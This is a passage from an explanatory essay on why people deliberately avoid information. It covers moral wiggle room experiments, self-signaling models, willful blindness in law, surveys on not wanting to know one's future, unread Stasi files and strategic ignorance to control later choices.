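In both experiments, everyone who did not look and whose interests turned out to conflict with the stranger's had taken A. Taking A is not selfish in itself, because it is the best guess even for a generous person who does not know the arrangement. But this does not explain why so many people were content to guess. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people who are fair when the payments are visible mainly dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

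Larson and Capra repeated the experiment because clicking the button took a little effort and delayed the payment, and because people tend to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. They replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payments and one that did not. Every chooser had to open one, so staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. The experimenters also could not tell who had chosen what. The main result held up, but only 27 of the 54 students made a choice, one in each pair.

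### Who looks and who does not

Many researchers have since run versions of the game. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. When participants could easily find out how their choices affected others, 40 percent avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the experimenters supplied it. Two of the researchers, Linh Vu and Margarita Leib, describe this as a fall from 55 to 39 percent in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*.

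A person may not look because she wants an excuse to take the money, because she would take it whatever she learned, or because she isn't paying attention. To distinguish these reasons, the researchers compared people who chose to look with people who were given the same information without asking. Those who looked were 7 percentage points more likely to make the altruistic choice. If inattention were the only reason for not looking, those who looked would be a random sample of all participants and no more generous than people who were simply told. So generous people are more likely to choose to look.

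Vu and Leib infer that some of the people who stay ignorant do so to have an excuse. But indifference alone could have produced the 7-point difference, although they say it could not. People who will take the larger sum regardless gain nothing from looking. If they click less often than others do, the people who click will be more generous than average even if nobody wants an excuse.

The 15.6-point fall is harder to explain by indifference, because people who would have been selfish anyway cannot reduce the number of altruistic choices. In a rough calculation from the two results, 55 of every 100 people would be generous if told the consequences. When people have to ask, 60 do, and about 62 percent of those, or 37 people, are generous. If finding out does not itself change how generous people are, the other 18 who would have been generous if told must be among the 40 who did not ask.

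On these figures, 18 of the 40 people who did not look would have given up money if someone had told them what was at stake. Some of the 18 may have wanted to avoid feeling obliged to do so. But if people had failed to look purely at random, the number would have been 22, which is not much higher. The totals show that ignorance makes people less generous, but not how many people were ignorant on purpose.

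### What not looking tells a person about herself

The choosers in these experiments were anonymous and the strangers could not see who had looked, so people seem to have been making excuses to themselves rather than to others. It is puzzling that this could work, since someone who avoids the facts knows that she avoided them.

Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, answer this with a model of self-signaling, in which people judge their own character from their actions, much as an outsider would. *Understanding moral wiggle room* (tho Pesch, 2023) gives two reasons people might need to do this. They may be unable to see all of their own motives, or they may expect to forget them later and remember only their actions.

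In the model, a person can do a generous act at a cost of c to herself. With probability p the act brings others a benefit of w, and otherwise it brings them nothing. She cares about that benefit to a degree θ, between 0 and 1. She first decides whether to find out if the act would help, and then whether to do it. Her utility is:

a(θW − c) − kI + μE[θ | what she learned and what she did]

Here a is 1 if she does the generous act and 0 if she does not. W is the act's actual benefit, either w or zero. I is 1 if she looks, and k is the cost of looking. The last term is her self-image multiplied by μ, which measures how much she cares about it. Her self-image is the average θ of all the people who would learn and do the same as she did. The population also includes some people who care only about money.

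Suppose that looking is free, c = 1, w = 1.5, p = 0.8 and μ = 0.4. Suppose also that θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the people who care only about money are too few to affect the averages. The model then has an equilibrium, a pattern nobody gains by departing from, in which people with θ above 0.5 look and those below do not. The average θ is 0.75 among those who look and 0.25 among those who don't. Only a completely selfish person would learn that she could help and then keep the money, so anyone who did this would have to conclude that her own θ is zero. Multiplying these three values of θ by μ gives the worth of each self-image, which is 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The table compares three people.

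| Degree of caring (θ) | Utility if she does not look | Utility if she looks | What she would do on learning that she could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.06 | Keep the money |
| 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.08 | Give |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.46 | Give |

The person at 0.8 looks because she wants to help when she can. The person at 0.3 would keep the money in any case, but would think much worse of herself for doing so knowingly. The person at 0.48 would give if she learned that she could help, because she slightly prefers giving to seeing herself as completely selfish. But giving would cost her more than she wants to spend on helping others, so she prefers not to find out.

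She can also truthfully tell herself that she would have done the right thing if she had known. The published version of the paper, *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017), describes ignorance as a way to preserve this belief. Her refusal to look counts against her, but less than knowingly acting selfishly would, because many moderately decent people also refuse to look.

The model allows willful ignorance but does not guarantee it. It has another equilibrium in which people think so badly of those who don't look that nobody with a self-image to protect avoids the facts. Grossman and van der Weele treat which equilibrium occurs as an empirical question. To explain why more people refuse to look than act selfishly when the effects on others are visible, they have to assume that enough completely selfish people look out of curiosity. This makes looking a weaker sign of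 good character, so some people who care a little about others don't look.

### Looking more when the facts are useless

Grossman and van der Weele tested the model by changing when participants could see which of two arrangements applied. Some participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara played the usual hidden version. Others first had to say what they would choose under each arrangement and could then click to see which one applied, but by then the information could not affect their choices.

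Fifty-four percent of those who could look before choosing stayed ignorant, compared with 26 percent of those who could look only afterward. One would expect the opposite if people valued the information for its use, since a fair-minded person needs it before she chooses and can do nothing with it later. But after committing to a choice for each arrangement, she has already revealed to herself how selfish she is, so ignorance no longer protects her. Most people then looked, apparently out of curiosity.

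In another experiment, in Frankfurt, a chooser could take €10 or €6 for herself, and had to click one button to learn the other person's payment or another to stay ignorant. In one version, staying ignorant cost €0.50, and some people paid it. As with the herpes tests, laziness alone cannot explain why someone would pay to avoid information. Participants also judged a selfish choice less harshly if the chooser had deliberately stayed ignorant than if she had known the consequences, as must be the case if the model is correct.

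Other research that Grossman and van der Weele cite suggests that this leniency is common. In one experiment, people were less likely to reject an unequal offer if the person making it had chosen not to know how it would affect them. In another, shoppers were reluctant to ask about a product's ethical qualities but considered those qualities when given the information.

It is less certain that people avoid knowing in order to protect their image of themselves. A 2015 experiment by Grossman, described by tho Pesch, tried to separate self-image from social image by varying what other people would learn about a choice and how likely the choice was to take effect. It found that people cared how they looked to others, but found no sign that they were protecting their self-image. People in a laboratory may also feel watched even when they know that nobody can identify them.

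### How much of the ignorance is deliberate

Comparing people who refuse to look with people who act selfishly when everything is visible assumes that concern for image explains the difference. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, point out that a generous person may fail to look because she is confused, inattentive or in a hurry, and then happily take the larger sum. To measure this, they ran the usual game and a version in which the chooser's payment went to a third person. There she could not gain by being selfish, so she needed no excuse. If she wanted to feel fair, she could look and pick the fairer option without giving up any money.

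In three of the four studies, most people still did not look. The first three studies took place online, with payments a tenth of the usual size, and the fourth used students and the original amounts.

| Did not look | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser's own money at stake | 67% | 72% | 65% | 62% |
| Only other people's money at stake | 55% | 55% | 52% | 41% |
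| Share of avoidance due to image | 19% | 24% | 22% | 34% |

Under the usual comparison, image concerns would have accounted for just over half of the avoidance in each of the three online studies. Exley and Kessler's own estimates are lower, and they consider them an upper limit.

They then tested other reasons people might not look. In one variation, Option A no longer paid the first person more than Option B did, so nobody had to trade one person's gain against another's, and neither arrangement was worse news. About 45 percent still did not look. But when people had to say whether they wanted to look before they could choose an option, only 20 to 25 percent declined. Indifference can't explain much of this, and many participants lacked facts they would have used, since more than 90 percent of people who received the same information without asking chose the option that was better for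 the other person.

Golman and colleagues' definition of information avoidance excludes people who miss the facts because they are not paying attention. The 40 percent in Vu and colleagues' analysis therefore probably overstates deliberate avoidance, as does the estimate that 30 percent of people avoid medical information. In Exley and Kessler's studies, 13 to 21 percent of people seem to have stayed ignorant to protect their image. A few more may have avoided the information for other reasons, such as not wanting to choose between two strangers.

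Larson and Capra made everyone decide whether to look, yet 53 percent refused, far more than in Exley and Kessler's version with the separate question. But Larson and Capra's choosers were few and had their own money at stake, so the experiments are hard to compare. Exley and Kessler also note that when Grossman and van der Weele moved the chance to look, they changed the task's layout and the information's usefulness as well as its effect on self-image. The people who paid to stay ignorant remain the clearest evidence that some of this avoidance is deliberate.

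A chooser's reason for not finding out makes no difference to the stranger. In Exley and Kessler's online studies, about a third of choosers took the larger sum when they could see that it hurt the stranger, compared with 53 to 59 percent when they had to ask whether it did.

### Why results differ between settings

*Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews why the results vary so much. In 14 published studies that used the game, the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 percent. The median was 44 percent, which was also the share in the original experiment.

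People look more often when looking is cheaper and when being fair would cost them less, and they look less often under time pressure. One would expect some of this variation if people weigh the benefits of knowing against the drawbacks, including what they might give up by being generous as a result.

The layout of the task also matters, but it is less clear why. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, ignorance was most common when it was the default, less common when people had to choose whether to look, and rarest when they had to act to avoid the information. Many people may not have been paying attention, or ignorance may be a worse excuse when a person has had to ask for it. Putting the decision to look on a separate screen greatly reduced ignorance in one study but made almost no difference in another.

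Asking people to guess how many others had stayed ignorant made them much more likely to look at how their choice would affect the other person, though the reason is still unknown. Describing the selfish choice as corrupt, or encouraging empathy for the other person, did not have this effect. Grossman and Hua also report that small changes in wording have had large effects in pilot studies.

Some experiments have found no effect, including studies with Norwegian participants, studies of donations and some games involving trust. But Regner (2016), in *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room*, found one in a trust game. The other player first decided whether to take a safe payment or trust the chooser with the outcome. Even after being trusted, choosers were more often selfish when the experiment gave them an excuse.

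Ignorance can also make people more generous. Grossman and Hua describe experiments in which some participants avoided learning what a generous act would cost them, so that they would not be tempted to keep the money. This behavior seems to be rare and easily disrupted by changes in wording or payment. But it shows that avoiding information does not by itself reveal a selfish motive.

### Willful blindness in criminal law

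Many crimes require that the defendant knew certain facts, so a person who plans to do wrong has a reason not to ask questions. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, a court may treat someone who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if he had known it.

The doctrine came up at the trial of executives of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. Grossman and van der Weele recount that top executives argued they were innocent because they had not known about any fraud, although they had told the company's lawyers not to look into its accounting. The judge told the jurors they could find that a defendant knew a fact if he had "deliberately closed his eyes to what would otherwise have been obvious to him".

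This instruction covers less than the game does. A chooser who doesn't click has an even chance of hurting the stranger, so the harm would not otherwise have been obvious to her. The instruction better fits an executive who forbids an inquiry because he suspects what it would find. It also allowed the jurors to infer knowledge but did not require them to.

In the self-signaling model, ignorance is worth choosing only because people judge it less harshly than knowing selfishness. The law removes that advantage in the cases it covers, since a defendant who avoided the facts can face the same verdict as one who knew them. He has no legal reason to avoid them unless he expects that nobody can prove he did so on purpose. He may still have a private reason, because a legal rule does not necessarily change how he judges himself.

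### Being fair and feeling fair

Whether the click helps a person depends on what she wants. Suppose one chooser in the original game values each dollar the stranger gets as much as 50 cents of her own. Another does not care about the stranger's money but wants to feel that she is fair. To her, knowingly leaving the stranger with $1 would feel as bad as losing $3, while taking the larger sum without looking would feel only as bad as losing 20 cents.

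| | Visible conflict, takes A | Visible conflict, takes B | Hidden, does not look | Hidden, looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the stranger to do well | 6.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 8.00 |
| Wants to feel fair | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.80 | 5.50 |

When the payments are visible, both women take B, so nobody could tell them apart. When the payments are hidden, the first woman gains 50 cents by looking, while the second loses 30 cents and would pay up to that much to stay ignorant. If the second woman looked and found a conflict, she would feel obliged to give up a dollar. If she found none, she would take the same $6 as before and save only the 20 cents of discomfort.

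Looking can remove an option that Good's proof assumes will remain, just as a positive test for Huntington's disease can. If the second woman finds a conflict, she can still take A, but she can no longer take it without knowing that it hurts someone.

Her reasons are partly hedonic and partly strategic in Golman and colleagues' sense. She wants to avoid feeling guilty, but she also expects that the information would change her behavior. Albert Speer, a minister in the Nazi government, gave a strategic reason for not asking about the extermination camps. He wrote that he had acted "from fear of discovering something which might have made me turn from my course". Speer had strong reasons to understate what he knew, so his account is poor evidence of how ignorant he was, but it does describe the motive of someone who wants to continue and suspects that the facts would give him a reason to stop.

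Real people probably have both wishes in different proportions, and the experiments cannot measure the proportions in any one person. A chooser who cared only about money would have no use for the information, because Option A pays her a dollar more under either arrangement. She would also have no reason to pay to avoid it. She would object to knowing only if someone, such as a court, might later hold the knowledge against her.

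## Declining to learn about one's own future and past

Some people decline to learn things about their own lives that have little to do with money or other people's interests. *Cassandra’s Regret* (Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, 2017) gives the example of James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA. He agreed to have his genome sequenced and published, except for the part that indicates his risk of Alzheimer's disease, which he did not want to see.

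### Surveys in Germany and Spain

To find out how common this attitude is outside medicine, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero commissioned home interviews with 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, chosen to match each country's population. Interviewers asked people whether they would want to know the answers to ten questions, five about unhappy events and five about mostly pleasant ones.

| Would not want to know | Germany | Spain |
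|---|---|---|
| When their partner will die | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| What their partner will die of | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| When they will die | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| What they will die of | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| Whether their new marriage will end in divorce | 86.5% | 85.8% |
| The result of a recorded soccer match they are watching | 76.9% | 70.4% |
| What they are getting for Christmas | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether there is life after death | 56.9% | 44.6% |
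| Whether a sapphire they bought abroad is genuine | 48.6% | 54.3% |
| The sex of their unborn child | 40.3% | 34.7% |

Only about 1 percent of people wanted to know the answer to every question. But the researchers picked events that seemed likely to make people hesitate and left out cases where knowing seemed to have only advantages, such as winning lottery numbers. The percentages therefore do not measure how often people refuse information in general.

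Some of the refusals also fall outside Golman and colleagues' definition of information avoidance. Testing the sapphire would cost €50, and the buyer could not return the stone, so many people may have thought the test a waste of money. With the soccer match, the presents and the baby, people will soon learn the answer anyway and are only declining to learn it early. But they have a new reason for declining, which is to enjoy the suspense or the surprise, so they may refuse even when they expect good news.

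Declining to learn about the unhappy events is more like refusing a medical test. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero argue that the answers would be useful, since someone who knew when their partner would die could decide how much to save and how to spend the remaining time. If the date and cause of death are fixed, knowing them helps only with planning, but if they can be changed, a smoker who learned that he would die of lung cancer could quit. The interviewers did not say whether the future could be changed, and people who assumed it could not had less reason to want the answer.

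### Anticipated regret

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain the refusals by anticipated regret, the expectation that one will later wish one had chosen differently. In their theory, a person imagines each possible answer and considers how much better or worse off she would be for having heard it. She then compares the most regret she could feel if she asked with the most she could feel if she did not, and chooses the option with the lower maximum. Decision theorists proposed this rule, called minimax regret, in the 1950s.

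In one example, a 50-year-old considers whether to learn when she will die. The figures show how each possible answer would change her satisfaction with life, compared with not knowing.

| | Early death | Average lifespan | Long life | Greatest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | −50 | 0 | +20 | 50 |
| Does not ask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

If a woman asks when she will die and learns that it will be early, she is 50 units worse off than if she had not asked. If she does not ask and the answer would have been a long life, she misses 20 units of relief. She avoids the larger possible loss by not asking. The same rule applies to pleasant events, where the possible loss from asking is suspense rather than peace of mind.

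The regret rule ignores probabilities. Suppose she has a 10 percent chance of an early death and a 40 percent chance of a long life. Asking would leave her 3 units better off on average, so she would ask if she maximized expected utility. Under the regret rule she refuses, and she would still refuse if the chance of an early death were one in a million. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero defend the rule for events whose probabilities are unknown or keep changing, such as divorce. The rule is less convincing when people have a good idea of their risk. In the PHAROS study, people were more likely to take the Huntington's test as signs of the disease appeared. Under the rule, the change in probability could not by itself explain this.

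Like the models of anxiety about medical tests, the theory explains avoidance only if knowing can hurt. If this woman cared about the date of her death only for making plans, an accurate answer would either improve her plans or leave them unchanged. No figure in the first row would be negative, so she could never regret asking.

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero tested the theory indirectly. They did not measure how much regret people expected to feel, but looked at other choices that might come from a wish to avoid it. People who preferred a sure sum to a gamble with a higher average payoff were more likely to refuse the answer on each of the ten questions, by an average of 4 percentage points. People who had bought optional insurance were more likely to refuse in 33 of 40 comparisons. These differences are small, and general caution might produce them without any thought of regret. The comparisons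 also reuse the same people's answers, so they are not independent tests.

The theory also predicts that people will be less willing to know as an event approaches, because more of their happiness is at stake. People over 50 were more likely than those under 36 to refuse each of the four answers about death, by about 4 percentage points on average. They were also more likely to refuse the answer about divorce, but that question asked everyone to imagine being newly married, so older people were no closer to the imagined divorce than younger ones. People who were actually married were slightly less likely to refuse it than unmarried people (84.0 percent against 87.6 percent). Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero count this difference as support for the theory, although they had predicted the opposite.

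### How far to trust hypothetical answers

Nobody can offer people the date of their death, so researchers cannot directly check whether they would turn it down. Expectant parents, however, do have to decide whether to learn the sex of their child. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero cite a Boston study of 1,340 women and their partners, who were questioned just before an ultrasound scan. Forty-two percent did not want to know. In a Dutch study of 210 women having a prenatal test, 31 percent did not want to know. Both figures are close to the survey results.

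This is reassuring about the question on unborn children, but that question is pleasant and the parents will have the answer within months. Hypothetical answers about frightening information can be badly wrong. Far more people said they would take a test for Huntington's disease than took it once it existed, so they underestimated their reluctance. People could also overestimate their reluctance. Someone suddenly asked whether they would want to know about their partner's death may say no just to stop thinking about it, and might decide differently if the answer were really available and they had time to consider its uses.

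### The files of the East German secret police

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, spied on the country's citizens. By 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees and 200,000 informants, many of whom reported on colleagues, friends or relatives. After German reunification, a December 1991 law gave people the right to read their own files.

Many former East Germans who think the Stasi may have kept a file on them have never applied to see it. *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation* (Hertwig and Ellerbrock, 2022) reports a representative survey of 2,317 people who had lived in East Germany and were at least 25 when the Berlin Wall fell. Of the 973 who thought there might be a file on them, only 28 percent had applied to see it. The Stasi archive had received about 2.17 million applications by the end of 2020. Hertwig and Ellerbrock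 estimate that it would have received about 5.25 million if everyone who suspected they had a file had applied.

These figures include people who never got around to applying, so the researchers looked for people who had decided not to. They described their project on the radio and in newspapers and invited responses from anyone who believed they had a file but had not asked for it. Of the 161 people who responded, 134 completed a survey at home and 22 others gave interviews averaging about two hours. The survey let people choose any number of 15 possible reasons for not applying, which the researchers had collected from public figures' statements, an event at a museum in Dresden and pilot interviews.

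| Reason for not reading the file | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| The information is not relevant to my life now | 78.4% |
| A colleague might have been an informant | 58.2% |
| A friend or relative might have been an informant | 54.5% |
| It might affect my ability to trust people | 44.0% |
| The bureaucracy involved | 40.3% |
| I already know what is in it | 38.8% |
| It is wrong to judge East Germany only by the Stasi | 38.1% |
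| The information may not be accurate | 29.1% |
| I would face difficult decisions | 27.6% |
| It would remind me of my own shameful behavior | 8.2% |

Of the 105 people who gave the most common answer, which sounds like indifference, all but one gave at least one other reason as well. Seventy-three feared that someone close to them had been an informant. One man repeatedly told the interviewer that the file was irrelevant because it could not change the past, but he also said that knowing who had informed on him could haunt him for life and destroy friendships.

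People could also cite bureaucracy when they had another reason for not applying. Hertwig and Ellerbrock say that applying is probably easier than getting a passport. One man had filled out the forms more than once without sending them, and said the procedure was too much for him. He suspected a former partner of betraying him, and he then added that he did not want to read who had done it.

Some people had political objections unrelated to the information in their files. One man considered the file his property and refused to ask the government of reunified Germany for permission to see it. He might have read it if it had arrived in the mail, in which case he was not avoiding information in Golman and colleagues' sense.

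People who worried about discovering informants had both hedonic and strategic reasons not to find out. One woman suspected her sister and feared that knowing would split the family. Another suspected the father of her younger daughter and preferred to give him the benefit of the doubt. Proof would be painful, and it would also force these women to choose between ending a relationship and continuing it with someone they knew had betrayed them.

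None of the 22 people interviewed mentioned that the file might clear the person they suspected. Hertwig and Ellerbrock see this as a sign that people were trying to avoid the greatest possible regret. But anyone who is unsure should expect some chance of good news. If a woman thinks there is a 60 percent chance that her sister informed on her, she should also think there is a 40 percent chance that a conclusive file would clear her sister. People who overlook this may be giving too much weight to the worst case, or they may be almost certain already and avoiding a painful fact, much as some investors avoid looking at a loss they know about.

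The study is better evidence than a survey about imaginary prophecies because these people could have requested real information, which could have changed whom they trusted and kept in their lives. They had also had about 25 years to change their minds, so they were not just putting off bad news for a few days, as an investor might.

The volunteers had responded to publicity about choosing not to know, so they may not be typical of everyone with an unread file. Many were also explaining a decision they had first made long before. None of those interviewed had been imprisoned or physically abused by the Stasi, and people who had suffered more may have had stronger reasons to look. Roland Jahn, a dissident who later ran the archive, learned from his file that a tutor's report had led to his expulsion from university and that his lawyer had been an informant. He said knowing this helped him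 take back the life the Stasi had stolen from him.

### Early bad news about oneself

Many people who chose not to read their Stasi files already suspected what they would find. *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (Eil and Rao, 2011) describes a similar situation in an experiment, where people who got disappointing early results about their intelligence or looks were reluctant to see the rest.

To check whether people had simply learned enough from the early results and lost interest, Eil and Rao included a neutral task in which the information did not concern anything people cared about in themselves. In that task, bad early signals did not make people less interested in learning more.

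People revised their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires after good news, but after bad news their revisions were erratic and took too little account of how strong the evidence was. This supports Eliaz and Spiegler's suspicion that people who avoid information also fail to update correctly on what they do learn, and that both habits help them manage their beliefs.

People can respond more to good news than to bad even when their self-image is not at stake. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Peysakhovich and Karmarkar in which people could bet on drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, knowing only the minimum and maximum number that could be red. They would pay more for the bet after learning that the minimum was higher than they had thought, but would not pay less after learning that the maximum was lower.

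### Paying for information that has no use

Many people pay for information that cannot affect their decisions. Eliaz and Schotter (2010), in *Paying for confidence*, hid a $20 prize in one of two boxes and let people choose a box. In a "high" state the prize was certain to be in box A, and in a "low" state it had a 60 percent chance of being there. Box A was the better choice in both states, so knowing the state could not help people choose.

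Even so, 18 of 23 people (78 percent) paid 50 cents to find out before they chose. Some may not have realized that the answer could not affect their choice. A second version should have made this obvious by requiring people to say first which box they would pick in each state, but 11 of 21 (52 percent) still paid.

In a third version, people chose a box first and could then pay to learn the state before finding out whether they had won. Only one of 21 paid. Eliaz and Schotter conclude that people wanted to feel confident while deciding and hardly cared about the information afterward.

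Their model adds a term for this confidence to the chance of winning. Suppose the two states are equally likely and this term is the square of the chance of winning. Without the information, a person has an 80 percent chance of winning, and her total is 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. With it, her total is 1 + 1 = 2 in the high state and 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96 in the low state, or 1.48 on average. If winning $20 counts as 1, the gain of 0.04 is worth 80 cents, which is more than the 50-cent fee, so she pays it. The squared term is a convex function of her belief, and Eliaz and Spiegler had proved that convexity makes people seek information.

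Eliaz and Schotter also tested whether people preferred to hear good news or bad. They added a middle state and let people pay to learn whether one particular state applied. Most of those who paid asked about the worst one. Eil and Rao found the opposite, but in Eliaz and Schotter's worst state, box A was still more likely than not to contain the prize. Learning this is much less upsetting than learning that one is unattractive, and people may have hoped to rule out the worst state.

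Curiosity can also lead people to seek answers they expect to hurt. In a 2016 experiment by Hsee and Ruan, people waiting for another task could pass the time by clicking pens, some of which gave a painful electric shock. They clicked more pens when they did not know which ones would shock them than when they did. They could have avoided the shocks by leaving the pens alone, and had nothing to gain from finding out.

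### Usefulness, feeling and understanding

The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) proposed an account that covers both avoidance and curiosity. They suggest that people decide whether to seek information by estimating whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding of the world. Each estimate can be a reason to seek the information, a reason to avoid it, or neither. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) summarize this account in *Not All Explanations Are Sought* to ask when people will read the explanations that AI systems offer.

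A Stasi file, for instance, might help a woman decide whom to trust and explain why she lost a place at university, but it might also hurt her by revealing that a friend informed on her. She will leave it unread if she expects the pain to outweigh those benefits. The people who clicked the pens also expected pain and no practical benefit, but they clicked because they wanted to know what each pen would do.

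People can misjudge all three effects. Beretta and Rinzivillo point out that people overestimate how much control they have, which makes some information seem more useful than it is. People also expect bad news to hurt more and for longer than it does, and think they already understand things better than they do. The last two errors can lead someone to refuse information she would have been glad to have.

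The account can fit almost any choice after the fact, because one can always assume that the feelings or the curiosity were strong enough. To test it, researchers have to measure the three estimates separately and see whether they predict what people do. The account also has difficulty explaining the third version of Eliaz and Schotter's experiment. Almost nobody would pay 50 cents to learn the state of the boxes after choosing, even though it would have told them just as much as before the choice and they were still waiting to hear whether they had won.

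### Whether avoidance is a general trait

If some people dislike information in general, those who ignore their bank balance should also decline medical tests. Emily Ho, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein designed a questionnaire, the information preferences scale, to measure how people differ in their desire for information. It describes situations in which a person could learn something that might be unpleasant but would help with later decisions, such as their estimated life expectancy. The situations concern health, personal finances and personal qualities, such as how others see the person.

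In *Measuring Information Preferences*, a 2021 study of more than 2,300 people, Ho and her co-authors found that a person's questionnaire answers were fairly stable over time and predicted whether they would accept or decline real information, even on subjects the questionnaire did not cover. This suggests a general tendency to seek or avoid information. But the same person could want information in one area and avoid it in another, so a single overall score leaves out a good deal.

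Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero's surveys show a similar mixture. People who did not want to know when they would die usually did not want to know the cause either (the correlation was 0.83 in Germany and 0.71 in Spain), but these two questions are nearly the same. The correlations between the questions about death and the one about divorce were only 0.22 to 0.32. Among the five pleasant questions the average correlation was 0.14, so wanting to be surprised at Christmas is a poor predictor of whether someone would want to know the sex of their child.

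## Staying ignorant to control later choices

A person can refuse information, even when it would not upset her, because she expects it to change her later choices, or other people's, for the worse. Economists call this strategic ignorance, and the avoided information is sometimes good news.

### Good news that leads to temptation

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study a person deciding whether to consume something pleasant now but harmful later. She does not know how harmful it is, but can find out for free. Her preferences are inconsistent over time. Economists often model such a person as a series of selves, each giving later harm less weight than her earlier selves would like.

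Suppose a woman will be offered cigarettes at a party tomorrow. Smoking would give her 4 units of pleasure and do 10 × θ units of harm later. She thinks there is a 0.6 probability that θ is 1 and a 0.4 probability that it is 0.6. Tonight she counts the harm in full, but she knows that at the party she will count only half of it.

| | Expected harm | Harm as she counts it at the party | What she does | Value to her tonight |
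|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays ignorant | 8.4 | 4.2 | Abstains | 0 |
| Learns that θ is 1 | 10 | 5 | Abstains | 0 |
| Learns that θ is 0.6 | 6 | 3 | Smokes | −2 |

If she stays ignorant, the harm just outweighs the pleasure and she abstains. If she learns that smoking is less harmful than she feared, she gives in, which she regards tonight as a loss of 2. The information therefore has an expected value of 0.4 × −2 = −0.8 to her, and she should refuse it. Golman and colleagues similarly describe nonsmokers who overestimate the risks of smoking and avoid learning the true risks in case they are tempted to start.

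Good's proof does not apply to the smoker, because her preferences will change before she acts. If she could commit tonight to not smoking, she could safely look at the information. Carrillo and Mariotti's result likewise holds only when the person cannot commit to what she will later consume or learn.

A weak will can also be a reason to seek information. Tonight the woman would approve of smoking only if θ were below 0.4, but at the party she will smoke whenever she expects θ to be below 0.8. Knowledge harms her only when the truth might lie between those values. If the milder possibility were 0.3 instead of 0.6, then without learning θ she would expect 7.2 units of harm, count it as 3.6 at the party and smoke, for a loss of 3.2 by tonight's standard. If she learned θ, she would smoke only when it is 0.3, for an average gain of 0.4 by the same standard.

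Her ignorance must also last until she has chosen. In the original example, she would want to look up the risk once she was at the party, because the information is worth 0.4 by her standard at that point. In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, though, each self has later selves to restrain and may stop learning for that reason. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that the equilibria with this kind of ignorance leave some selves better off than complete learning would, and none worse off.

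### Protecting confidence

Bad news can also make a person give up too early. In a 2002 model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, which Golman and colleagues summarize, people put too little effort into tasks whose rewards come later. They avoid learning their true ability because overconfidence makes them try harder, which offsets some of the shortfall.

Suppose a student must decide next week whether to study for an exam. Studying will take 3 units of effort, and passing is worth 10 units to her. If she studies, her chance of passing is 90 percent if she is talented and 50 percent if she is not, and she thinks both are equally likely. Today she wants to study in either case, but next week she will value passing at only half as much. If she stays ignorant, she will expect a 70 percent chance of passing, value that chance at 3.5 and study. If she learns that she is not talented, she will value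 her chance at 2.5 and give up, although studying would have been worth 5 − 3 = 2 by today's standard. She has a 50 percent chance of being untalented, so a free test of her talent would leave her 1 unit worse off on average.

Avoiding the test helps only a student who is confident enough to study without it. If she thought she had a one in eight chance of being talented, she would give up anyway, and the test could only help. Hurt pride is therefore a better explanation than motivation for why people in Eil and Rao's experiment avoided their results after a disappointing start.

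Discouraging information can make people perform worse. Golman and colleagues describe a study by Goulas and Megalokonomou of Greek students who had to take a national exam twice. Students used to see their own and their classmates' first scores before the second exam, until a policy change ended this. On the second exam, low achievers who had seen the scores did 0.3 standard deviations worse than low achievers who had not, while high achievers who had seen them did 0.2 better than those who had not.

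Rogers and Feller studied a large online course in which students graded three essays by classmates. Of the students who happened to receive average essays, 68 percent finished the course, compared with 45 percent of those who received excellent ones, though classmates' work did not affect anyone's chance of passing. The students did not choose which essays they saw, so the studies do not show whether people foresee this effect and try to avoid it.

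### Working without knowing the pay

In *More effort with less pay*, Huck, Szech and Wenner (2025) gave participants in Berlin an hour to type 60-character strings backward. Each participant had an equal chance of earning €1 or 10 cents per correct string. Some could choose whether to learn their rate before they started or at the end, while the experimenters made that choice for others. Everyone had a magazine to read if they did not feel like working.

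| What participants knew about their rate | Average correct strings, free to choose | Average correct strings, no choice |
|---|---|---|
| It was €0.10 | 17.7 | 20.7 |
| It was €1 | 25.5 | 26.2 |
| It was one or the other | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| It was €0.55 | – | 24.7 |
| It was €0.80 | – | 27.9 |

Knowing the rate was useful, since people who knew it did more work when it was high. Yet 30 of the 95 people with a choice (31.6 percent) declined to learn their rate. These 30 worked at least as hard as those who knew they were earning €1. They completed more strings, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

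People whom the experimenters kept ignorant also did well, so those who declined to look were not simply harder workers to begin with. If the two pay rates were equally likely, people who declined would earn €16.50 on average for their 30 strings, while those who looked would earn about €13.65, though with less effort.

Golman and colleagues cite an early version of this experiment as evidence that people stay ignorant to keep up their motivation. Seven of the 30 who declined said they wanted to avoid being discouraged by a low rate. But eight gave nearly the opposite reason, that knowing they were on the high rate would make them tense.

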